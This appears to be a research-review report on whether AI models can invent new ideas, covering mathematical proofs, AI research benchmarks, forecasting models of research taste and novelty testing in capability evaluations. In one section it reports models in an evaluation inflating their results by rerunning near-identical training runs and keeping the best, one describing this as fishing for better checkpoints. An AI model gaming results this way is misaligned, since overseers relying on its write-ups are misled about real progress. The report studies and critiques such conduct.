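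Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, argues that even within mathematics the jump involves several different abilities. One is importing a concept from science, as Andrei Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai did when they used entropy from physics to distinguish abstract dynamical systems. Another is turning an existing practice into a mathematical object, as Alan Turing did in 1936 by formalising how a human clerk follows a rulebook. Gangloff thinks the obstacle for AI systems is recognising that such a practice is worth formalising, because programs that search for mathematical objects start with the type of object already fixed.

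Gangloff wrote in August 2026 that AI mathematics had mostly produced witnesses, which are single objects such as a counterexample or a better construction. Gangloff conjectures from this pattern that models only recombine known pieces. If so, some kinds of invention would be impossible for them however long they ran. The October proofs weaken the pattern, because the proof about Thompson's group has to rule out every possible family of almost unchanged sets, which no single witness could do.

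The same proofs do not refute Gangloff's stronger claim, since Xie found no new foundational theory among them, but they test it poorly because people had already posed the questions. The Einstein test would be a better test of Zahavy's claim because the model would have to find the premises itself, as well as what follows from them.

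## What does this mean for forecasts of automated AI research?

Many forecasts of explosive progress assume that AI systems will soon do AI research themselves, with each generation helping to build a better one. This process is called recursive self-improvement. Most machine learning research needs much smaller leaps than general relativity did, and a forecast depends on how good models' ideas are at that level. Forecasters therefore don't have to decide whether a language model could have invented general relativity.

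### A bottleneck calculation

Research output depends on engineering, experiments, computing power and the quality of the ideas that researchers choose to test. Suppose a researcher takes two days to think of an idea and eight days to code it, test it and analyse the results, and one idea in ten works. A success takes 100 days on average. If AI makes the coding, testing and analysis ten times faster but doesn't speed up the thinking, each idea takes 2.8 days and a success takes 28. Research becomes about 3.6 times faster, even though AI sped up 80% of the work tenfold.

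Computer engineers know this pattern as Amdahl's law. If a share f of the time goes on ideas and AI makes everything else k times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/k)

| Share of time spent on ideas | Rest 3 times faster | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.7 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 20% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

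Nobody has published a good estimate of f. The research group Epoch AI has listed more than 60 tasks in AI research and development and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it, but the ratings don't show how much time each task takes. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. That percentage isn't a good estimate of f either, because one decision about which approach to pursue may take weeks of thought and determine hundreds of later experiments.

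AI could also supply the ideas, though they might be worse than the researcher's. Suppose a model proposes ideas instantly but only one in 100 works. If each test takes 0.8 days, a success takes 80 days on average, much longer than with the researcher's ideas. At least one in 35 of the model's ideas would have to work for it to be as fast. But if testing were 100 times faster than originally, a success would take about 21 days with the researcher's ideas and only 8 with the model's, even at one in 100.

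Whether weak ideas are good enough therefore depends on how much computing time it takes to test them. AI can write the code for an experiment quickly, but a training run that takes 1,000 hours on a graphics processor (GPU) takes just as long whether a person or an AI proposed it.

### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI built InnovationEval to test whether a model can invent a machine-learning technique as good as one that people recently published. The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access.

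On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower, and at equal training time it achieved only 15%. Owen's longer report of the same name (2026) puts Fable 5 at 2%, which the summary treats as no improvement. Even Sol's 15% is poor evidence of a new idea, because the gain seems to have come from older methods the model already had access to.

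Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. If a method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above its true average, even if the method has no effect. The models' reasoning referred to this effect, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Epoch excluded these gains, but a company that relied on the models' write-ups would have counted them as progress.

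Epoch then tested newer models, but their training data probably included the SDPO paper, so the runs were not a clean test of invention. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial reimplementation of SDPO, and it searched the starting code for the technique's name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results.

These contaminated runs still help to interpret the clean ones. Both models apparently knew the method, but neither matched the original paper's result, so some of the earlier models' shortfall may have come from poor execution. Fable 5 could have had an idea as good as SDPO and dropped it after a badly run experiment, as Fable 5.1 did with SDPO itself.

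The test also covers only one human technique, SDPO, which is a published success. Falling far short of it doesn't show that the models' ideas were worse than a typical team's would be with the same budget. A newer benchmark, FrontierML, covers 25 machine-learning research challenges and gives agents 12 hours to develop their own experiments and metrics. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that all five models tested fell below the target.

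### Two unpublished questions

Work on SDPO aims to improve a score, but many research projects begin with a question and no agreed measure of success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference submissions, then had the submissions' authors review the agents' work. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was built for.

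Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional GPU credit. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired their computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help. The human authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

| Criterion | Personas | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
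| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Originality was the highest score for the personas paper and tied for highest for the other. Both human authors also said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. The agents had not seen the papers, although the published literature may have led both groups to similar ideas.

A bigger problem was that the agents then tested their most ambitious hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and rejected them too soon. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and found many of the flaws that the human reviewers later criticised, but the agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction. Both agents stopped with more than half their model budget unspent.

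Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether to call this a lack of creativity, poor judgement or an inability to abandon an approach. The distinction matters for a forecast because better brainstorming would not have helped an agent that discarded good hypotheses after weak tests, whereas a reliable judge of research might have. The AI reviewers look promising as judges, but both papers were bad, so the negative reviews don't show that the reviewers could recognise a good one.

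Two projects are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. But they pointed to specific flaws, such as concluding from a few failed signals that no useful signal existed. Nearly all the same failures appeared when the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and different software. Unlike Epoch, the researchers found no significant cheating. The agents dropped attractive claims and reported negative results instead, so the failures don't depend on dishonest reporting.

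### New concepts, attempt by attempt

*Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured how novelty changes during a run. It used ten machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, where thousands of people had published solutions. Each attempt began with a new plan and ended when the code ran successfully and received a score.

One of Bhushan and colleagues' measures is the share of algorithmic concepts in an attempt that no earlier attempt in the same run had used. An attempt with four concepts, one of them new, scores 25%. On 300 attempts, the measure's correlation with human ratings of novelty was 0.51. GPT-5's ratings reached 0.73 when it was given the same instructions as the human raters, so the researchers used its ratings for their main results. Novelty fell during a run for both agents and people, as they moved from trying different approaches to refining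 one.

All these measures count a concept as new if the agent hasn't yet used it in that run, even if it appears thousands of times in the training data. Another measure compares each solution with 877 to 3,747 public human solutions to the same competition. On its novelty scale from 0 to 4, agents using GPT-5 averaged 1.42 and people who had won gold medals averaged 0.74. Yet only 21% of the GPT-5 runs performed well enough for any medal. Changes in novelty from one attempt to the next were almost uncorrelated with changes in performance.

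The comparison with gold medallists probably makes the agents look better than they should, because the human solutions date from after the competitions ended, when their authors could study and build on the leading approaches. Irrelevant solutions can also score highly on this scale. Solutions written for a different competition, with a different kind of data, averaged 2.39, higher than any agent working on the right problem. Bhushan and colleagues reasonably point out that the agents scored well below this level, so they weren't just producing unrelated code, but this doesn't show that the unfamiliar part of a solution was a good idea.

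A forecast that counted only new concepts would miss whether agents can abandon an unpromising approach. In one run, a GPT-5 agent classifying diseases of cassava leaves reached the maximum novelty score on its fourth attempt, then refined that approach for six more without meaningful improvement. GPT-5 is a 2025 model, but the Opus 4.8 agents also had trouble changing course.

### Is recombination enough?

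On one view, automated research can go a long way without deep new ideas. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, assumes that much AI research consists of optimising software and designing and testing experiments, and that a great deal of this is software engineering. If so, models would need high competence rather than genius.

The NanoGPT speedrun supports this view. In this public contest, people try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 77 records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. In a classification of the records made with help from Claude Code, techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries account for a factor of 6.7, adaptations for 3.0 and ideas invented during the contest for 1.6. Multiplied together, these factors roughly equal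 the total speedup.

But the contest began with an old design, so many published improvements were available to import. Only one of the first 20 records used an invented idea, compared with about a third of the later ones. That one was Muon, a new method for updating a model's parameters. It cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, and developers later used it in much larger models. Recombination may therefore be enough until few useful ideas are left to combine, and an invention like Muon then adds a new one.

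Automated researchers have also beaten people at some measurable tasks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents develop training methods to reduce ten problems, such as deception and flattery. Each agent could search the literature and test a method in about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, and starting from the human ideas didn't help the agents. The people had at most eight hours, so the study doesn't show how the agents compare with a long human project. It is still good evidence that quick, low-compute tests can compensate for limited insight when a benchmark measures the right thing.

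The agents can succeed without new concepts. The AI company Prime Intellect ran several models on a speedrun without internet access and found that none produced a fundamentally new method. The successful techniques all resembled published ones. However, the models differed considerably in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results, so some were much better than others at using familiar ideas.

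Tests that use little compute can also mislead researchers about large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of an algorithm that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. An agent that tried it only at the small scale could easily reject it. Davidson thinks such algorithms count only slightly against an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, given how companies probably measure algorithmic progress.

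Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take recursive self-improvement seriously but see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. The mathematical proofs of 2026 fit this view, since each had a precise statement to prove and a way to check the result. Kapoor and colleagues' evidence on open-ended tasks comes largely from the study of two unpublished questions. They helped write that study, so it isn't independent support.

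The main disagreement is about how much of the work at a leading AI company is open-ended. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. If a company can turn most of its research into problems with a reliable score, models' failures on open-ended questions would barely slow it down. But someone has to choose the score, and a poor choice could direct thousands of experiments at the wrong goal.

### How forecasts represent research taste

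Forecasters usually call the ability to choose good experiments "research taste", and some of their models leave it out. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, doesn't treat taste and software engineering as separate skills. METR therefore uses its model to predict when automation will arrive, not how fast AI will improve afterwards.

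The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, separates the two skills in its AI Futures Model, a version of which came out in December 2025. Taste enters the model in several steps:

1. An AI system's taste, measured in standard deviations above the median human researcher, rises with the logarithm of effective compute (computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the software).
2. An exponential turns this into a multiplier. If each standard deviation multiplied taste by 1.6, a system three standard deviations above the median would have about four times its taste, and one six above would have about 17 times.
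3. AI systems replace the researchers whose taste they exceed, and the company's taste is the average over everyone who remains.
4. Research effort is taste multiplied by the number of experiments the company can run in a given time.

The model then calculates how quickly software efficiency, S, improves:

growth rate of S = research effort / S^β

Here β describes how much harder further progress becomes as software improves. Suppose β is 0.5, AI does all the research and the rate of experiments stays the same. Each doubling of S makes the next doubling about 41% harder, so progress speeds up only if the doubling also raises taste, the quality of the AI's choices, by more than 41%. In this simplified case, whether an explosion happens depends entirely on how fast taste improves.

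A single multiplier can't distinguish a system that chooses well among known methods from one that invents new ones. For example, in an earlier simulation of AI takeoff, a team with taste T draws T possible experiments at random and runs the best. If the experiments' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a single draw averages 0.5, the best of four averages 0.8 and the best of nine averages 0.9. Under this rule, better taste brings the team closer to the best experiment in the pool but doesn't add new kinds of experiments.

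Averaging taste across a company is also questionable, because one excellent researcher can set the direction for hundreds of others. A few human experts might keep an otherwise automated company productive for longer than you would expect from the average. But one AI system with excellent taste could also improve every project at once.

Ideas matter more if software drives most progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He also writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. A forecast based on those estimates probably attributed too much progress to computing power and too little to algorithms.

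This makes rapid progress without much larger training runs more plausible, but it doesn't show that AI can supply the algorithms needed. The gains could have come from a few deep inventions or thousands of small adjustments, made by people or by models. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to find out which algorithms work. Even if AI wrote all the code, a shortage of GPUs could still slow the research.

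### Which assumptions should change

The evidence most clearly challenges the assumption that automated coding and automated research will arrive together. The agents in the Kirgis study could do the engineering but failed to produce good research, and the models in InnovationEval did badly even with a clear score to improve. Forecasters should allow for a gap between the two milestones, but the experiments give no good estimate of its length because each tested a few models at a single point in time.

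Forecasts should also include the time people spend checking automated research. In the earlier example, AI made testing ten times faster and a success took 28 days. If a person also had to spend a day checking each idea's results, a success would take 38 days, and the overall speed-up would fall from 3.6 to 2.6. This delay may not last, because more honest models or better automatic checks would remove much of it.

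There is now less reason to think that models must invent new concepts before they can accelerate research. Familiar methods have produced large gains in the speedruns and on the alignment benchmarks, and an AI system that only recombined them faster would still speed up a company's work. It is unknown how far such a system could go before it ran out of useful combinations.

How quickly taste will improve is also very uncertain. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have, and Prime Intellect found large differences between models, so low scores in mid-2026 are weak evidence about taste in 2028. A forecaster who expected taste to rise smoothly with effective compute could still expect that after these results, but might have to assume a lower starting level.

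Other assumptions in these forecasts have little to do with new ideas. METR points out that one parameter in the AI Futures Model, which controls whether the length of tasks AI can complete grows faster and faster, could move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Tests of originality don't narrow that range, and they don't show the limit on how many experiments researchers can usefully run in parallel. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a July 2026 report arguing that limits of this kind could delay a technological singularity even after AI has automated research.

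Better evidence exists inside the companies, but outsiders can see little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on non-public information about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about what it meant.

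## How should capability evaluations test for new ideas?

AI companies and government institutes test strong models before release to find out whether the models could help people do serious harm or greatly speed up AI research. Most of these capability evaluations use tasks the testers already know how to solve. Such a test can overstate a model's ability if the model remembers the answers, or understate it if the model can find methods the test's writers didn't foresee.

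OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Concerned about contamination, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a review by the consultancy noze. Memory may explain part of the drop, but the newer flaws may also be harder, and with only 20 of them the score could easily be off by 20 points. *Path to Astra* also reports that during this test the model found and used two flaws that the software's maintainers didn't know about. A scorer that checked only for the 20 listed flaws would have missed these two.

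### What the thresholds require

Some developers publish capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before deployment for models that reach the "High" level, and also during development for those that reach "Critical". OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework remains the foundation of its approach. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July.

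The table gives the thresholds most relevant to new ideas. Its description of OpenAI's self-improvement threshold comes from an online critique, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*.

| Company and area | Threshold | Does it mention originality? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI research | Models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research | No |
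| OpenAI, AI self-improvement (Critical) | Model generations improve five times as fast for several months | No |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity (Critical) | A model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies" against such targets | Yes |
| Anthropic, chemical and biological weapons | Separate thresholds for non-novel and novel weapons | Yes |

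Neither threshold for AI research depends on where the ideas come from. In Anthropic's example of doubled progress, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). A system that only recombined known methods could cross this threshold if it worked fast enough, while one that had a single brilliant idea each year might not.

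This makes sense if the danger is the speed of progress. But a company also has to judge in advance whether a new model could replace its researchers, and that depends partly on how good the model's ideas are. In February, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached an earlier version of its threshold, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Better tests of original ideas could make part of that judgement less subjective.

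According to the critique of OpenAI's threshold, the threshold would take effect too late. At five times the usual speed, seven months would bring almost three years of ordinary progress. Its other objections are that OpenAI doesn't define "generational improvement" and that the GPT-5.5 system card lists no outside evaluators for self-improvement.

The cybersecurity threshold mentions novelty but doesn't specify whether a strategy has to be new to the model, to the target's defenders or to the whole field. In Anthropic's policy, "novel" describes the weapon, and the test is whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of a rare specialist. Evaluators can't write an answer key for a design that doesn't exist, and publishing a realistic test would be dangerous.

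### A network with no planted route

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures models' hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model has to break into by itself. Testers deliberately left a way into earlier ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with no planted route. Both Astra models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

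According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute credited the two models with "original and experimental security research". The models formed and tested hypotheses about the network and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

The design rules out several other explanations. The range was new, so a route through it is very unlikely to have been in the training data. The models had no internet access and no human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. If its chance of success had been below 78% per run, 12 independent successes would happen less than 5% of the time. But all 12 runs were on the same network, so they are weak evidence of how often the model would succeed on others.

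The test had other limits. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and no security team was watching the network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended. The next version will test breaking into the network separately from moving around inside it.

These results are good evidence that the models worked out a route nobody had shown them, but weaker evidence that they invented a technique, because a new route may use only well-known techniques. To tell whether any technique was new, security specialists would have to compare the decisive steps with published research.

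The institute considers its results consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside security evaluation, concluded that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two evaluators may disagree only about what counts as hardened, so a threshold that uses the word needs to define "hardened" as carefully as "novel".

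### What a claim of novelty should report

For King, the strongest evidence of machine discovery is success on an unsolved problem, with the conditions recorded before anyone knows the result. Suppose a company announces that its model has found a new way to keep bread from going mouldy. King's recommendations imply that the company should report six things:

1. The question, fixed in advance. A dated document sets the goal, such as a standard loaf that stays free of mould for 14 days without any of the usual preservatives, and explains why existing methods don't achieve it.
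2. The information and tools available. These include the model's version and knowledge cutoff, every document it opened and the equipment it could use.
3. The human contributions. The record shows who chose the question, who suggested looking at sourdough bacteria and who corrected the model's mistakes.
4. All the attempts. If the model tried 60 recipes and two worked, the company describes all 60.
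5. A prior-art search. It covers the sources the model could consult as well as the published record.
6. An independent check. Another laboratory bakes the loaves. King considers a review by another language model insufficient.

Leaving out failures can make ordinary results look impressive. If a novelty check wrongly passes 2% of unoriginal ideas, a company that generates 500 such ideas will get about ten false discoveries, and could publish only the three most convincing. Readers wouldn't know about the other 497. Failures need interpretation too, because a good idea can fail if the equipment used to test it is faulty.

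### Applying the list to a benchmark

*TruthInsightBench* (2026) asks coding agents to make their own discoveries from real scientific data. Its 40 tasks come from studies published between 2018 and 2024 in ten fields. Each agent gets the data and a neutral goal, but not the study's conclusions. A fixed AI judge scores the agent's claims on 29 items. Four agents built on the same model scored between 58 and 61 out of 100.

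| What a novelty claim needs | What the benchmark provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| An unsolved question, fixed in advance | Fixed goals and data, with credit for findings the original study didn't make | Questions without published findings, since each dataset comes from a published study |
| Information and tools | The data, the agents' versions and a literature cutoff for each task | Knowledge of what the base model had read in training |
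| Human contributions | People choose the data and goals, and agents do the analysis | Datasets that people haven't already selected because they contain findings |
| All attempts | Results for four agents on the same 40 tasks | Repeated runs, which the paper leaves to future work |
| A prior-art search | An AI judge's novelty score | An expert's search for each claim |
| An independent check | Code and results that the judge can inspect | Expert review or a new experiment for each claim |

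The agents earned 8 to 9 of the 10 points for novelty, but these scores are hard to interpret because each task's literature cutoff is earlier than the original study's publication. If a model remembered the study's main finding, and the judge compared it only with the earlier literature, the finding would look new. The paper acknowledges this kind of risk and claims only "protocol-level blindness, not absolute contamination freedom".

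The low scores are more informative, because memory of the original study would be more likely to raise them than to lower them. The agents earned about 2 of the 15 points for testing their claims against controls, and almost none of the 10 for showing that a result held in other data. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of how well agents test ideas than of whether the ideas are new.

### Used-up tests and slow experts

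A private test becomes much less useful once its tasks can enter training data. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing its hardest range, and two models solved it on first use. Running the test was quick and inexpensive by comparison: *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026) reports a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 per run for the model.

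Developers also release new models faster than evaluators build new ranges. OpenAI published its Critical assessment of GPT-6 Astra on 1 September and launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. A range that every new model can solve still shows differences in efficiency (GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429), but it can no longer show whether a model has gained a new capability.

Evaluators can save some of this work by using results that scientists haven't released. King points to CASP, a contest in which teams predict the structures of proteins before the experimental answers come out. First Proof similarly uses unpublished proofs. These tests still need a steady supply of researchers willing to delay publication and of problems in the fields where the risks are greatest.

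Expert review is another bottleneck. In *TruthInsightBench*, four agents each made about four claims on each of 40 tasks, or about 640 in total. If an expert needed three hours to search for earlier versions of each claim, reviewing them all would take 1,920 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. *TruthInsightBench* therefore argues that expert grading can't keep up with agents that improve through repeated testing, and proposes using experts only to calibrate and audit an automatic judge.

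Experts could reduce the work by checking a random sample of the claims. Checking 60 would take 180 hours and give an estimate of the share of new ones to within about 13 percentage points. Experts could also check every claim that a safety decision depends on. An automatic judge would still assess most claims, but evaluators would know roughly how often it was wrong.

An attack that uses only familiar methods can do as much damage as a novel one, so familiar methods that work should be enough to trigger safeguards. Novelty still matters for safety because defenders prepare mainly for techniques they know, and evaluators write their tasks around the same techniques. A model that can invent others may be more dangerous than its score suggests.

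### Searching a secret corpus on request

A developer can search its own training corpus for a claimed discovery, but outside testers can't. The developer could give them much of the information they need without publishing the corpus:

- It could run searches on request. Testers would submit the model's answer and a description of each main step in several vocabularies, and the developer would return the closest passages, or at least their number, dates and types. The search should include fine-tuning data and the model's own attempts from reinforcement learning.
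- It could provide an earlier version of the model. If the version from before reinforcement learning also solves the problem, the later training probably didn't supply the idea.
- It could keep complete records of the run, including the reasoning, the documents the model opened and the failed attempts. Anthropic already plans to keep central logs of all critical AI-development activities, mainly to detect security threats and worrying behaviour. Similar logs could show who or what contributed an idea.

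Testers would need to check the search. They could mix in 50 paraphrases of widely copied web pages, which are almost certainly in the corpus, and 50 passages written the day before. If the search found the original pages for only 40 of the paraphrases, it would be missing about a fifth of such matches. An exact match for one of the new passages would suggest a fault in the search.

Developers have reasons not to share the results of searches of their training data. Anthropic publishes its risk reports with redactions to protect details about its training methods and the organisations it works with. Search results could also reveal which books, websites or private data a company used, which would interest competitors and copyright holders. In biology or cybersecurity, the matching passages might be dangerous to share.

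A trusted reviewer could address many of these objections by running a limited number of searches inside the company and publishing only the conclusions. Anthropic's policy already provides for outside review of its risk reports, so the company could add corpus searches to the reviewer's work. Readers would still have to take the reviewer's word for what the searches found, as they do with much of METR's October assessment of Anthropic.
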